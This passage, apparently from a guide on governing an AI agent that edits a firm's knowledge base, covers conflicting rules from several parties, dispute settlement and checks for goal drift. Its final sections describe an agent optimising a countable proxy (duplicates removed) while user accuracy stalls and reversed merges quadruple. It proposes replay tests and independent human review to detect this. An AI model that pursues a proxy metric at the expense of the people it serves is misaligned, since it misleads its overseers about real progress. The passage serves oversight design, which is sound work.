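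The agent can satisfy the first five rules by doing nothing, so it always has a permitted option under them. The sixth rule requires it to act, but only by telling someone. If that rule instead required the agent to erase the data, there could be cases where no set of changes would satisfy both it and the first rule.

### When the rules leave nothing to do

Each party has a reason to ask for another rule, because it gets the protection while others bear the delay. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes a week and each rule independently blocks 20% of them. Eight rules would let 168 changes through, and 20 rules would let through only 12. Real rules overlap, so more changes would survive, but adding rules would still reduce the number.

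Bhatt and colleagues faced an extreme case when training models on company files. Under their principle, employees may use a model only if they can access every document it was trained on. A model trained on all of a company's files might therefore have no permitted users. Instead, they look for large groups of people who share access to large groups of documents, which means accepting either fewer users or fewer documents.

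Uncertain labels can restrict the agent just as extra rules do. If 4,000 of the example firm's 10,000 documents have an unknown hold status, the first rule keeps the agent from acting on 40% of the knowledge base. The lawyers could clear most of these documents by folder, starting with canteen menus and printer guides.

Leaving an agent idle is risky because documents still go out of date. The firm should log which rules block each proposal. For example, a rule that a lawyer must approve every changed number might be the only thing blocking 60 corrections a week to phone extensions and server addresses. The firm can then limit the rule to amounts of money and deadlines.

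### Who sets the weights and settles disputes?

Each party should define the limits it understands. The lawyers decide which records to hold, and the security team decides who may read what. Neither should decide how much a quick answer is worth, because slow answers don't hurt either of them. Departments that do the work can estimate the values vⱼ, and someone responsible for the whole firm's results, such as the chief operating officer, should approve them. The team that runs the agent shouldn't approve them, because it could choose values that make its own results look good.

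The same executive can settle disputes between departments, but can't waive a legal duty. If security wants version A deleted and the lawyers want it kept, the executive can ask whether the legal hold covers more than the lawsuit requires, but can't ignore the hold. Until someone decides, the agent should leave the disputed page alone. Each decision should have a deadline, and the reason for it should be written down so the firm can make a rule for disputes that recur.

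*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* adds that permission to read a shared rule shouldn't include permission to change it, and that a change by one department can affect agents that work for another. Finance should therefore hear about a new HR travel rule before the agent publishes it, even if HR owns the page.

### Has one goal taken over?

A goal that is easy to count, such as fewer duplicates, can crowd out the others even if it isn't in the formula, for instance because a manager asks about it every month. The firm should therefore track at least one measure for each party. Suppose it sees these results after six months:

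| Measure | Party | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pages | Security | 3,000 | 900 |
| Monthly running cost | Those who pay | €2,000 | €1,700 |
| Held-out questions answered correctly | Users | 74% | 73% |
| Merges that authors reverse | Authors | 2% | 9% |

The agent has removed 2,100 duplicates, but users are no better off, and the share of its merges that authors have to undo has quadrupled. The number of duplicates removed seems to have become the real objective.

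The firm can test which goals determine the agent's decisions by running it again on a saved copy of last month's knowledge base, leaving one goal out of its instructions each time, and counting how many decisions change. If leaving out the goal of reducing duplicates changes 600 of 1,000 decisions and leaving out users' success changes 30, reducing duplicates determines most of the agent's decisions. The firm should also repeat the run with the full instructions, because a language model may decide some cases differently by chance.

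The replay can miss the effect of a goal that overlaps with another. If fewer duplicates also mean lower cost, leaving out either goal may change little because the other still favours the same merges. The firm should then leave out both. A replay can't detect pressure from people, such as reviewers who approve every merge because their manager likes the falling count. To detect that, the firm can ask authors who had no part in the approvals to judge a random sample of the merges.
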